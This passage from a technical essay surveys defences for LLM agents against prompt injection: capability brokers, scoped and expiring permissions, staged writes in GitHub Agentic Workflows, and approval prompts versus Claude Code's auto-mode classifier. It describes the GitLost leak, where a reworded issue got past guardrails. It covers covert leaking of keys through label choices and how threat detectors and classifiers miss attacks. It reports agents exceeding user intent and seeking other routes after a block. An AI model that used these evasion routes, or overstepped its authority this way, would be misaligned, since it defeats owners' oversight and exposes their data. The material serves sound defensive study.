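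`tcpdump` unexpectedly failed to look up machine names because it did so only after entering capability mode, when it could no longer open the configuration file that the lookup needed. A programmer can fix such a problem once, but a coding agent keeps running into it because it often learns which file it needs from the file it has just read.

### A narrower nightly job and issue triager

The administrator can get much of the benefit without Capsicum by running the agent under another account:

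```
... | head -n 200 |
  sudo -u reader agent "Explain these errors." > report.md
```

`sudo -u reader` runs the agent as `reader`, an account that can't open the log, edit the settings or restart the server. The agent can still write its report because the shell opens `report.md` as `deploy`. The agent could also contact other machines and read files open to every user. Capability mode would prevent both, but a visitor could still make the report wrong.

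For repairs, the administrator could let `reader` start one fixed script that restarts the server and accepts no arguments. A visitor couldn't use that permission to run any other command.

An issue triager can have even less authority. Cline's could run any shell command, although its main task was to respond to a bug report. If a triager only has to choose a label, the program that starts it could create a permission like this for each new issue:

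```
issue:    812
action:   add one label
choices:  bug, documentation, question
uses:     1
expires:  in 5 minutes
```

For issue labeling, limiting authority comes close to solving the problem. GitHub's event supplies the issue number, and the title plays no part in creating the permission to label that issue. Cline's GitHub token could write to issues in general, so a small program would have to keep the token and accept only a label from the model. A stranger's title could then cause at most a wrong label on the stranger's own issue, as with the labeler that OpenAI repaired.

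### Using a secret without seeing it

The small program that keeps the triager's token is a simple broker. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, extend the idea to agents that need web keys or logins for remote machines:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker and asks for permission to do something specific, such as sending one type of request to one web address.
2. The broker checks the owner's policy and returns a handle that works only in that session.
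3. The agent submits the handle and the contents of its request.
4. The broker checks the destination and the format of the contents, adds the secret key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the answer.

For SSH, which administrators use to run commands on remote machines, the broker runs the command itself and checks the remote machine's identity first.

When Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal a web key, CapSeal never leaked it, while two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time. No system leaked an SSH secret. The tests showed no advantage for CapSeal in preventing misuse, because no system used a credential outside its permitted scope. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

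The advantage with web keys follows from the design, since an agent can't reveal a key it never had. This would matter in a case like Cline's, where someone used a stolen npm token about two weeks after the apparent tampering with the cache. A broker for that token might still have let an intruder publish during the attack, but there would have been no token to steal. CapSeal also can't check whether a permitted request is a good idea. An agent allowed to send text to a web address could include a customer's details.

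### Whether capability checks are authorisation

Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that software for building agents often confuses deciding which tools an agent may use with deciding whether a particular call is acceptable, given the values the model has chosen. If an agent may use a tool that changes where a shop's income is paid, a check that covers only the first decision will let it enter an attacker's account number, because the tool is permitted and the number has the right format.

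Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent used, but none checked by default whether the values in a tool call were authorised, though developers could add such a check. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out the change to the attacker's account.

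A control called ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account was not on a list written by the owner. ScopeGate also limits payments and can require a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted to being blocked. An earlier version accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount because the check for amounts above the limit never caught it. Small programs that enforce permissions can have bugs too, although a programmer can fix this kind permanently.

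One reply is that a capability, as Hardy meant it, identifies both an action and its object, while Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gate" identifies only the action. To be a capability in Hardy's sense, a right to use the refund tool would have to be narrowed to a right to refund one order, up to its price, to the card used to pay for it.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), which cites Mellafe Zuvic, presents a system along these lines. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, so the system won't send money to an account number found only in an untrusted document. On AgentDojo, the system reduced the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% for GPT-4o. Without attacks, it lowered the task completion rate by 7.2 percentage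 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only changed the text of an answer. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields it didn't mark as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. An owner who doesn't know next month's tasks is likely to leave more gaps.

AGENTCAP also lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refused request, and by default it shuts the agent out after three refusals in a row. This limits an attacker's chances to probe the policy. But if a visitor to the web shop could provoke three refusals in a row, they could stop the nightly job.

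The reply is right about the word "capability", but it accepts Mellafe Zuvic's main point. A permission has to cover the values in a call as well as the tool, and the owner must set its limits, because a model that could extend its own permissions could be persuaded to do so.

### Who may fill in each part of a permission

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which applies a rule of this kind to every part of a permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a GitHub project, but hidden text in a PDF names a different project. A list of permitted websites wouldn't help, because both projects are on GitHub.

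IntentCap gives each part of the permission a single source:

| Source | What it may set | In this task |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen files, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the project |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract, save and report |
| Tool description | How to call the tool | The fields of a GitHub issue |
| Results during the run | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

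A model drafts the permission, but a fixed program decides whether to accept it. The program checks that the project's name was copied from the user's request and that the draft allows nothing the user didn't authorise. The permission to open an issue ends after one use. The PDF can influence the text of the issue, but not which project it goes to. The same check would also catch an accidental error, such as the agent mistaking a table heading for the project's name.

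When Zheng and colleagues replayed events from four benchmarks, IntentCap accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have refused. To test whether separating sources mattered, they merged IntentCap's four sources into one trusted source. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events that it should have refused, or 94%. These were recorded events, so the results don't show how IntentCap would perform against attackers who tried to get their text labelled as the user's.

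IntentCap treats a user's message as the user's intent, which is dangerous in shell scripts because a script can paste 200 log lines into that message. The prototype does not let text of uncertain origin set destinations or approvals, but it can apply this rule only to text that has been identified as uncertain in origin.

### Rights that outlast their purpose

Even a well-chosen permission can last too long. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a monitor that grants temporary rights during a task and withdraws them afterwards. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to another:

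1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for access to the second file. The owner's contract for the task allows this request, so PORTICO issues a handle for that file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it withdraws the handle.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses. The file's name is still in the conversation, but the name alone no longer gives access.

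The agent can't keep a right by claiming to still need it, or gain access to files the contract rules out. PORTICO refuses shell commands it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves them.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. After the rights should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to use them again, and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases with a live model, the agent received a planted instruction to reuse an old right to change files, alter a code repository or contact a server. All six attempts succeeded when the rights were not withdrawn, and none succeeded when they were.

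The results confirm that the withdrawal works, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old rights in practice. They also show that PORTICO can reduce the number of runs completed. In one set of coding tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. When agents had only the initial rights and could not ask for more, the success rate was 21%. In another set, based on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some contracts ended a right too early or gave the agent no way to get it back.

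Making rights expire is probably worth the trouble for scheduled jobs, because rights such as those granted with OpenClaw's "Always allow" otherwise last until the owner revokes them. PORTICO would end each right when an event occurs that a trusted program can observe, such as a passed test.

### Adding provenance to the permission check

A permission system can also use the kind of provenance graph described in the previous section. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks just before each tool call. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect and tries to cut that route. The permission check works out what the call would do and compares each effect with rights derived from the user's request.

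Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. The other defences may have done unusually badly, though. CaMeL allowed up to 36% of AgentDojo attacks in these tests, whereas AgentDyn had reported that it allowed almost none.

A smaller experiment separated the effects of PACE's parts, using one model and 1,167 cases from all the benchmarks. A third part adapts calls so that the agent refuses less often. The table shows the results for two of the benchmarks as percentages.

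| Parts switched on | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Path check | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Permission check | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Both checks | 0.0 | 65.2 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| All three parts | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The path check alone prevented attacks by blocking most of the work, and adding it to the permission check made almost no difference. This suggests that an owner should start with permissions, though it doesn't show that provenance is useless, because the permission check already uses the origin of some values. The share of completed tasks also fell by half in the AgentDyn sample, whereas PACE reduced it by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks.

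PACE's strongest guarantee is a proof that, under certain conditions, an unsafe flow represented in its graph can't complete. The proof covers a stricter version of PACE than the one that did well in the experiments. The tested version could restore a call that the path check had blocked if the permission check accepted it.

### What narrow rights leave open

Capabilities solve Hardy's problem by preventing a program from using one party's right to carry out another party's request, but they don't help when the program uses the correct right for a bad reason. *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack.

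According to *Confused deputy*, a post in an online discussion group, limiting a program's authority protects it from confused deputy attacks if the program refers to things only through capabilities. Many ordinary programs don't meet this condition. Agents have particular difficulty meeting it because they read text to decide which capability to use. For example, if a support agent holds a separate capability for each of 200 customer records, a message from one customer could still lead it to open another's. If it held only the capability for the sender's record, it couldn't open any other.

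Narrow rights also can't guarantee that the agent sends only harmless information to a permitted place. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for agents that pass work to other agents. The monitor lets an agent pass on only rights it already has, and cancels them all when the user cancels the task. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 test cases and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked every one.

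However, Tran-Truong and colleagues also proved that if outsiders can observe a permitted destination, no monitor of this type can prevent leaks to it without examining what the agent sends or how much. Suppose an agent may post comments on a public issue. A monitor that checks only the sender, the action and the destination cannot distinguish a useful comment from one that contains a password, so it must allow both or refuse both.

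Even the issue triager's labels could carry a secret. If it could choose from eight labels, each choice could reveal three bits:

```
log2(8)  =  3 bits per issue
128 / 3  ≈  43 issues to reveal a 128-bit key
```

This attack is unlikely in practice because the attacker would have to control the model's choices very precisely. The simplest protection is to keep the key out of the model's input, as CapSeal does.

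Broad tasks are harder to protect. A triager needs only one small permission because its owner knows all the acceptable outcomes in advance. The owner can't list them for a task like "Fix whatever is wrong with the server", and the permissions needed to fix an unknown fault may also allow the stage to cause new ones.

Suppose one of the web shop's known repairs is to raise a timeout in the server's settings. A capability to edit the settings file would let the agent make that repair, but it would also let the agent redirect every visitor to another website. The administrator could instead allow the agent only to set the timeout between 10 and 60 seconds. A visitor who misled the agent could then do little harm, but the agent could fix only the faults the administrator had foreseen. A new fault at 2:30 a.m. would have to wait for the administrator unless the agent already had the right to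 edit the whole file.

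## What is gained if the model may only propose changes?

To repair an unexpected fault at night, the web shop's agent would need broad rights that a visitor could then misuse. The administrator could instead have the agent write down the change it wants. The agent keeps its `reader` account, which can't change the server, and ends its run by adding lines like these to a file:

```
{"action": "set_timeout", "seconds": 45}
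{"action": "edit_settings", "patch": "..."}
```

After the agent exits, a small program running with the rights of `deploy` reads the file. It sets the timeout to 45, which is within the allowed range of 10 to 60, and saves the other change for the administrator to review in the morning. Each line in the file is a staged write, a change that a model proposes and stores as data and a separate stage checks and carries out. The agent can propose a repair that nobody foresaw, but the server doesn't change until the program or the administrator accepts it.

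### How GitHub Agentic Workflows handles a stranger's issue

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, is built around staged writes. A developer describes a job in plain language, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow that runs an agent such as Claude, Codex or Copilot. In an ordinary Actions job, every program can reach the same keys and files. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the product's design, assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

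Suppose a project uses such a workflow to answer bug reports, and a stranger opens an issue:

1. GitHub filters what the agent can read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a ranking based on the author and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the text. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, then from people with no history. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, an agent on a public project by default receives nothing that ranks below the collaborators' content. A maintainer can admit a single issue with a label or, if the owner has set this up, a thumbs-up.
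2. The agent runs in its own container and can read from GitHub but not write to it. Separate programs hold the keys for the model and other services, and forward the agent's requests.
3. A firewall lets the agent contact only the internet domains on the owner's list.
4. To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that adds the request to a file as one line of structured text. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
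5. Fixed rules limit the proposals. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires checks of the format, the number of changes of each type, the text, the links, the target project and any references to other items, in that order. Some checks also run as soon as the agent calls the tool, so that it can correct a mistake.
6. A model looks for threats. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes three yes-or-no verdicts, on prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. A single "yes" normally stops the writes, and so does a failure of the detection itself.
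7. A separate job makes the changes, with only the permissions that they require. In GitHub's *Example*, a maintenance workflow that reads newcomers' issues, the software blocks every type of change that the owner has not listed in advance.

The table assumes that the stranger's text has got through the filter and now fully controls the agent.

| Layer | What still holds | What the stranger can still do |
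|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Other low-ranking GitHub content stays hidden | Use the text that got through |
| Isolated agent | The agent can't reveal keys it never had, or write to GitHub directly | Read whatever the agent may read, and run up the model bill |
| Network limits | Unlisted sites stay out of reach | Send data to a listed site |
| Staged writes | Nothing on GitHub changes while the agent runs | Propose any type of change the owner has listed |
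| Fixed checks | The number, format and destination of the changes stay within the owner's limits | Choose the wording of a comment |
| Threat detection | Nothing for certain | Try to mislead the second model too |
| Write job | The job can't exceed its own permissions | Have it carry out a harmful proposal that passed the checks |

The threat detector is the weakest of these if a stranger already controls the agent. By default, it uses the same model as the agent and reads the original prompt, which may contain the stranger's text. The detector's different instructions may help, but an attack that worked on the agent could well work on the detector too. An owner can choose a different model, add an ordinary scanner for secrets, or turn detection off.

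The system also has a "warn" mode, in which it publishes flagged comments under a caution notice but blocks flagged merges and label changes. A caution notice is useful for doubtful advice but does little good if the comment contains a password.

The write stage can become a confused deputy too. For code changes, GitHub describes a process that holds an access token and searches for the project in a folder where the agent can write. An agent could plant a project there whose settings point to a different repository or make Git start a program. GitHub's specification therefore allows the search to use only a Git command that reads settings, and requires a check against the owner's list of permitted repositories before anything is sent. Similarly, the web shop's program can safely accept a number from the agent, but not a file path or a command.

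### What one run may leave for the next

GitHub's agents can also keep files between runs, in a cache like the one an intruder probably used to get into Cline's release process. The specification divides these files into four branches, one for each level of the input filter. A run that admits strangers' text saves its notes on a low branch, and a run restricted to merged code never loads them. The less trusted run can still read notes saved by the more trusted one. Each cache's name also contains a short hash of the filter's settings, so changing the settings starts a new cache.

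This amounts to labeling each session by the least trusted GitHub content that the run may read. It would keep the nightly job's notes away from a more trusted job, but wouldn't separate Monday's note from Tuesday's repair. The filter covers only content that the agent gets through GitHub's tools, so text from a permitted website could presumably also influence a high-level note.

Caches from before this scheme are another weak point. If the software finds one, it imports the files at the highest level, although nobody knows who influenced them. The specification says an old cache will never match the new names, but contradicts this by keeping a general fallback name so that old caches can load. GitHub also acknowledges that someone who controls the machine could alter the stored branches directly.

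### GitLost

Noma Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, has shown that an agent can leak private data while its write stage works as designed. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) dates the disclosure to 7 July 2026.

According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow that Noma tested started whenever somebody assigned an issue. It read the issue and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The attack had three stages:

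1. An outsider opened an issue in a public repository. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes it as a plausible request from sales leadership.
2. The agent fetched files from a public repository and a private one.
3. It put their contents in its comment, where anyone could read them.

GitHub's guardrails stopped some versions of the request, but a small change in wording got past them.

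A staged write offers no protection here if the rules permit the harmful proposal. The owner had allowed the workflow to comment on that issue, and a comment can contain the text of a private file. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that attackers could bypass with the right wording. That seems fair, since an agent without access to private repositories could not have leaked their contents, whatever the model produced.

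The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not added the documentation warning Noma proposed. In an undated post, GitHub Next acknowledged that its system tracked private data but could not yet prevent leaks between repositories. By 1 October, the specification required the software to keep private data out of public destinations by default. This is Denning's rule that secret data may not flow to a public place, and it addresses the cause of GitLost better than another guardrail in the prompt would. An owner can still turn the protection off, except in strict mode, where the compiler rejects any workflow that tries to do so.

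### One of three labels

A comment gives a misled agent a lot of room. The web shop's administrator can leave it almost none by accepting only three answers:

```
answer=$(sudo -u reader agent "Reply with one word: ignore, restart or call." < errors.txt)
case "$answer" in
  ignore|restart) ;;
  *) answer=call ;;
esac
```

The script then does nothing, restarts the server or calls the administrator. `case` compares the whole answer, so "restart" followed by anything else doesn't match. The script treats an invalid or empty answer as "call", which is the safest choice and prevents a failed run from becoming a fourth signal.

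If the agent has no other way to affect anything, these three outcomes limit how much information it can pass on. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and three possibilities need slightly more:

```
log2(3)      =  1.585 bits per run
128 / 1.585  ≈  81 runs to pass on a 128-bit key
```

At one run a night, leaking the key would take 81 nights. If the job ran every ten minutes, it would take thirteen and a half hours, so frequent jobs need more care. In either case, the attacker would have to observe what the script did each time, in addition to overcoming the difficulties of leaking a key through an issue triager's labels.

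GitHub's specification allows comments of up to 65,536 characters, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives a default limit of 1,024 kilobytes for a code patch. The table compares the most each type of output could carry, assuming that comments use only the 95 printable ASCII characters.

| Output | Calculation | Maximum per run |
|---|---|---|
| One of three labels | log2(3) | 1.6 bits |
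| Comment | 65,536 × log2(95) | about 430,000 bits |
| Code patch | 1,024 × 1,024 × 8 | about 8.4 million bits |

A label also can't contain a sentence, so it can't carry a visitor's instruction to another model the way the summary of job applicants did. Most owners would probably value this more than the protection against a slow leak.

A small answer can still do harm. A visitor needs less than two bits to make the model answer "ignore" on the night of a break-in. The administrator should therefore choose labels that are all tolerable when wrong, perhaps by having an independent program raise an alarm when errors pass a certain number. The calculation also covers only the answer. Someone who could measure how long the model took might learn a little more, and GitHub excludes such hidden channels from its threat model.

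The administrator also loses the explanation, which was half of the original job. The agent could write it to a separate file for a person to read, as long as no program acts on it.

### A pipe between two sandboxes

The script depends on `reader` having few rights, and an administrator can easily grant it too many. Sandlock, a tool for sandboxing processes, can restrict each stage separately. The claim behind it, from March 2026, is that a pipe between two separately sandboxed processes restores a kernel-enforced boundary.

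In the nightly job, the process that runs the model could receive the log lines and contact the model's provider, but couldn't open the shop's files or restart anything. The process at the other end of the pipe could restart the server, but couldn't open the log or use the network. A visitor who took over the model would have only the first process's rights. To affect the server, the visitor would have to get something useful through the pipe.

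A Unix pipe drops the record of who wrote the text, but it also gives the owner one place to check everything that passes through it.

The claim is sound for access to files and networks, as long as the two processes share no other route, such as a folder where both can write. It doesn't extend to the meaning of the text, so a receiving shell or agent may still act on a visitor's command. The sandboxes and the three-label check therefore work best together, because the sandboxes force everything through the pipe and the check lets only a label out.

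### The 2025 catalogue of design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for building agents on the same principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of model, so each pattern gives up some of an agent's flexibility.

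| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted data can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into a choice from a fixed list and never receives the results. | Nothing the model does, because the model doesn't read the data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data. | The contents of those actions, such as the body of an email |
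| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and gives a restricted answer, and another stage combines the answers. | The answer for that item |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the text. | The results that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL. | The values that the program handles |
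| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it. | Whatever the text influenced before its removal |

The three-label script is the map step of map-reduce, applied to a single item. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend something close to it for an assistant that finds and sorts a user's files. One model reads each file and may answer only with yes, no or a category from a fixed list. A malicious file can then cause its own move to the wrong folder, but it can't affect any other file.

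The paper rejects two simpler designs for that assistant. A model with a full shell could run any command that a file contained. Even if the plan were limited to `find` and `mv`, a planted instruction could have the assistant find private files and move them to a public network drive.

Sandlock's two processes can enforce the separation in the dual-model and map-reduce patterns, because the kernel would block the reading model from using anything outside its sandbox. GitHub's workflows fit the catalogue less well. Like the action selector, they offer a fixed list of changes, but the agent chooses from it after reading a stranger's text and then fills in the wording. This falls short of the researchers' standard, because the stranger's text can still cause a public comment, as it did in GitLost. An owner could meet the standard by allowing only outcomes that are harmless no matter who chooses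 them.

### When the proposal is a program

Some useful work doesn't fit on a fixed list. A coding agent, for example, has to write code. On GitHub, it can propose that code in a pull request, a set of changes that others can review before it becomes part of the project.

The agent's changes leave its container as a patch, which a separate job applies to a new branch and submits as a pull request. The pull request is a draft by default, and the agent can't override that setting. According to GitHub, the job also rejects patches to certain files unless the owner permits them. These include lists of software packages, instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, and any top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, such as the one that holds a project's workflows. Restricting changes to instruction files closes one route by which a single misled run could influence all later ones.

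Harmful code can still sit in an ordinary source file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a misled agent that adds a line of code requiring a malicious package, without downloading the package. The build then fails, and the developer may install the package to fix it. GitHub's protection of package lists would stop the agent from declaring the package, but not the developer from installing it by hand. Similarly, an agent that can't contact an attacker's server could add code that contacts it when the program runs on someone else's computer.

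The patch therefore passes from a stage that has almost no permissions to people and machines that have many. By default, GitHub doesn't start a project's automated tests on these pull requests, so the new code doesn't run immediately. But when a maintainer tests the code on a laptop, it runs with the maintainer's access to files and keys, which the agent never had.

A staged write doesn't always need a person's approval either. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that the system may publish content or even merge pull requests automatically, depending on the owner's settings. The merge option is experimental and has its own policy checks. In its specification, GitHub argues against manual approval as a general solution because it creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That argument is reasonable for a label, which a maintainer can correct in seconds, but weaker for code, because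 no fixed check can decide whether a change to a program is a good idea.

When a change does reach a reviewer, GitHub provides better evidence than the nightly job's `report.md`. The pull request's text normally ends with a link to the run that produced it, and the run's stored files include the prompt, the patch and a log of network requests. A reviewer who suspects a change can look for the stranger's issue behind it. The records don't show which sentence in the issue led to which line of code, so the reviewer still has to judge the code.

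The amount of code can also become a problem. GitHub's limits apply to each run, with no total across runs. By default, a run may open one pull request that changes up to 100 files. If a project let its agent open pull requests in response to strangers' issues, someone who opened 20 issues in an evening could leave the maintainers with 2,000 changed files to review.

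## When does human approval work as oversight?

A maintainer who receives 2,000 changed files from an agent can at least open them before the code runs. Someone supervising a coding agent at a terminal usually has less information, because the software shows only the next command and asks whether to allow it.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Suppose the web shop's administrator runs the log job by hand one afternoon, using an agent that asks before each command. The agent reads the log, and the terminal displays this:

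```
Run this command?   make reload
```

`make` runs the steps listed in a file called a Makefile, so the administrator can't tell from the approval prompt what the command will do. The prompt also doesn't identify the log line that led the agent to propose the command. It would look the same whether the agent was responding to the server's own error message or to text a visitor had put in a request.

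*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes `make clean && make` to remove old build files and rebuild the program. The command deletes only the build files in one project, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and links 31 of them to prompts that displayed a command but not its effects. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. An attacker may also try to make the displayed action differ from the one that runs, so the software has to execute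 exactly what the person approved.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of whether people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

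The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, though some of it may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

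The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had no production server or private files of their own at stake, so they may have assumed that a mistake would do no harm. But the dangerous command was in plain view, whereas a real one might be inside a script. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Still, even if people caught dangerous commands at three times the 13.6% rate in their own work, they would miss most of them.

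Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

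Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, however. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives when the user is already deciding what to do next, so people probably read it more closely than a command. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, and Anthropic doesn't say how many dangerous plans users caught.

Plan approval also has two weaknesses. The agent can read files and run exploratory commands before it writes the plan, so a stranger's text may already have influenced the plan. Once the user approves, Claude Code offers to continue in auto mode, where the user no longer reviews each command.

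### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the current documentation, describes the order in which auto mode checks an action:

1. It applies the owner's own rules. It first sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the later checks.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with some exceptions.
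3. It sends most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the work.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second analyses the same input at greater length. On tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a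 pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which could contain text that a stranger aimed at it. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore loses some information about provenance. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

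This design suits an agent that fetches its own data. In the nightly job, the log lines arrive with the administrator's request, so the classifier could treat a visitor's sentence in the logs as the administrator's permission.

Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the user sees permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. In a headless run, the agent normally skips the blocked action and continues with other work.

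### A person and a classifier in series

An owner might hope to get the best of both by requiring a person and the classifier to approve every command. Anthropic's study contains enough information to work out the effect. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
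|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Out of every 100 dangerous commands, the number that would run is:

```
person alone       910 / 1,053  =  86.4%   about 86
classifier alone   116 / 1,053  =  11.0%   about 11
both in series     110 / 1,053  =  10.4%   about 10
```

Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore stop fewer than one additional dangerous command in 100, and a person would have to answer every prompt.

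If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, both would miss 0.864 × 0.110, or 9.5 commands in 100. The actual figure is slightly worse. At their usual rate of 13.6%, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they blocked only six. Apparently, the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

There are other reasons to doubt that a person and a classifier make independent errors. Both may miss damage hidden inside a script, and a person who knows that software has already checked a command may pay less attention to it. The testers in Anthropic's study answered ordinary prompts, so the table doesn't reflect this loss of attention.

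Many systems use a different arrangement, in which the classifier allows what it considers safe and sends only the rest to a person. A dangerous command then runs if the classifier misses it or if the person approves it:

```
(116 + 800) / 1,053  =  87.0%
```

With reviewers like those in the study, letting people overrule the classifier would be no better than having no classifier. The calculation is pessimistic, since a person who receives a rare prompt with a warning should be more careful than a tester who has just approved 50 harmless ones. But an owner who allows overruling is relying on that extra care, which the study didn't measure.

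### Independent tests of the classifier

The 89% rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases, where the danger depended on what the user meant. They wrote 128 requests, such as one to cancel "stale jobs" on a cluster where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of the agent's 142 unsafe actions, or 81%.

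Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier does not review. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them later in the version history. In these tests, though, the files controlled running jobs and stored data, so an edit could cancel a job as effectively as a command. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

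Ji and colleagues point out that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since the test in April 2026. The results still suggest that a classifier is much better at recognising a dangerous command than at deciding how far a vague request extends.

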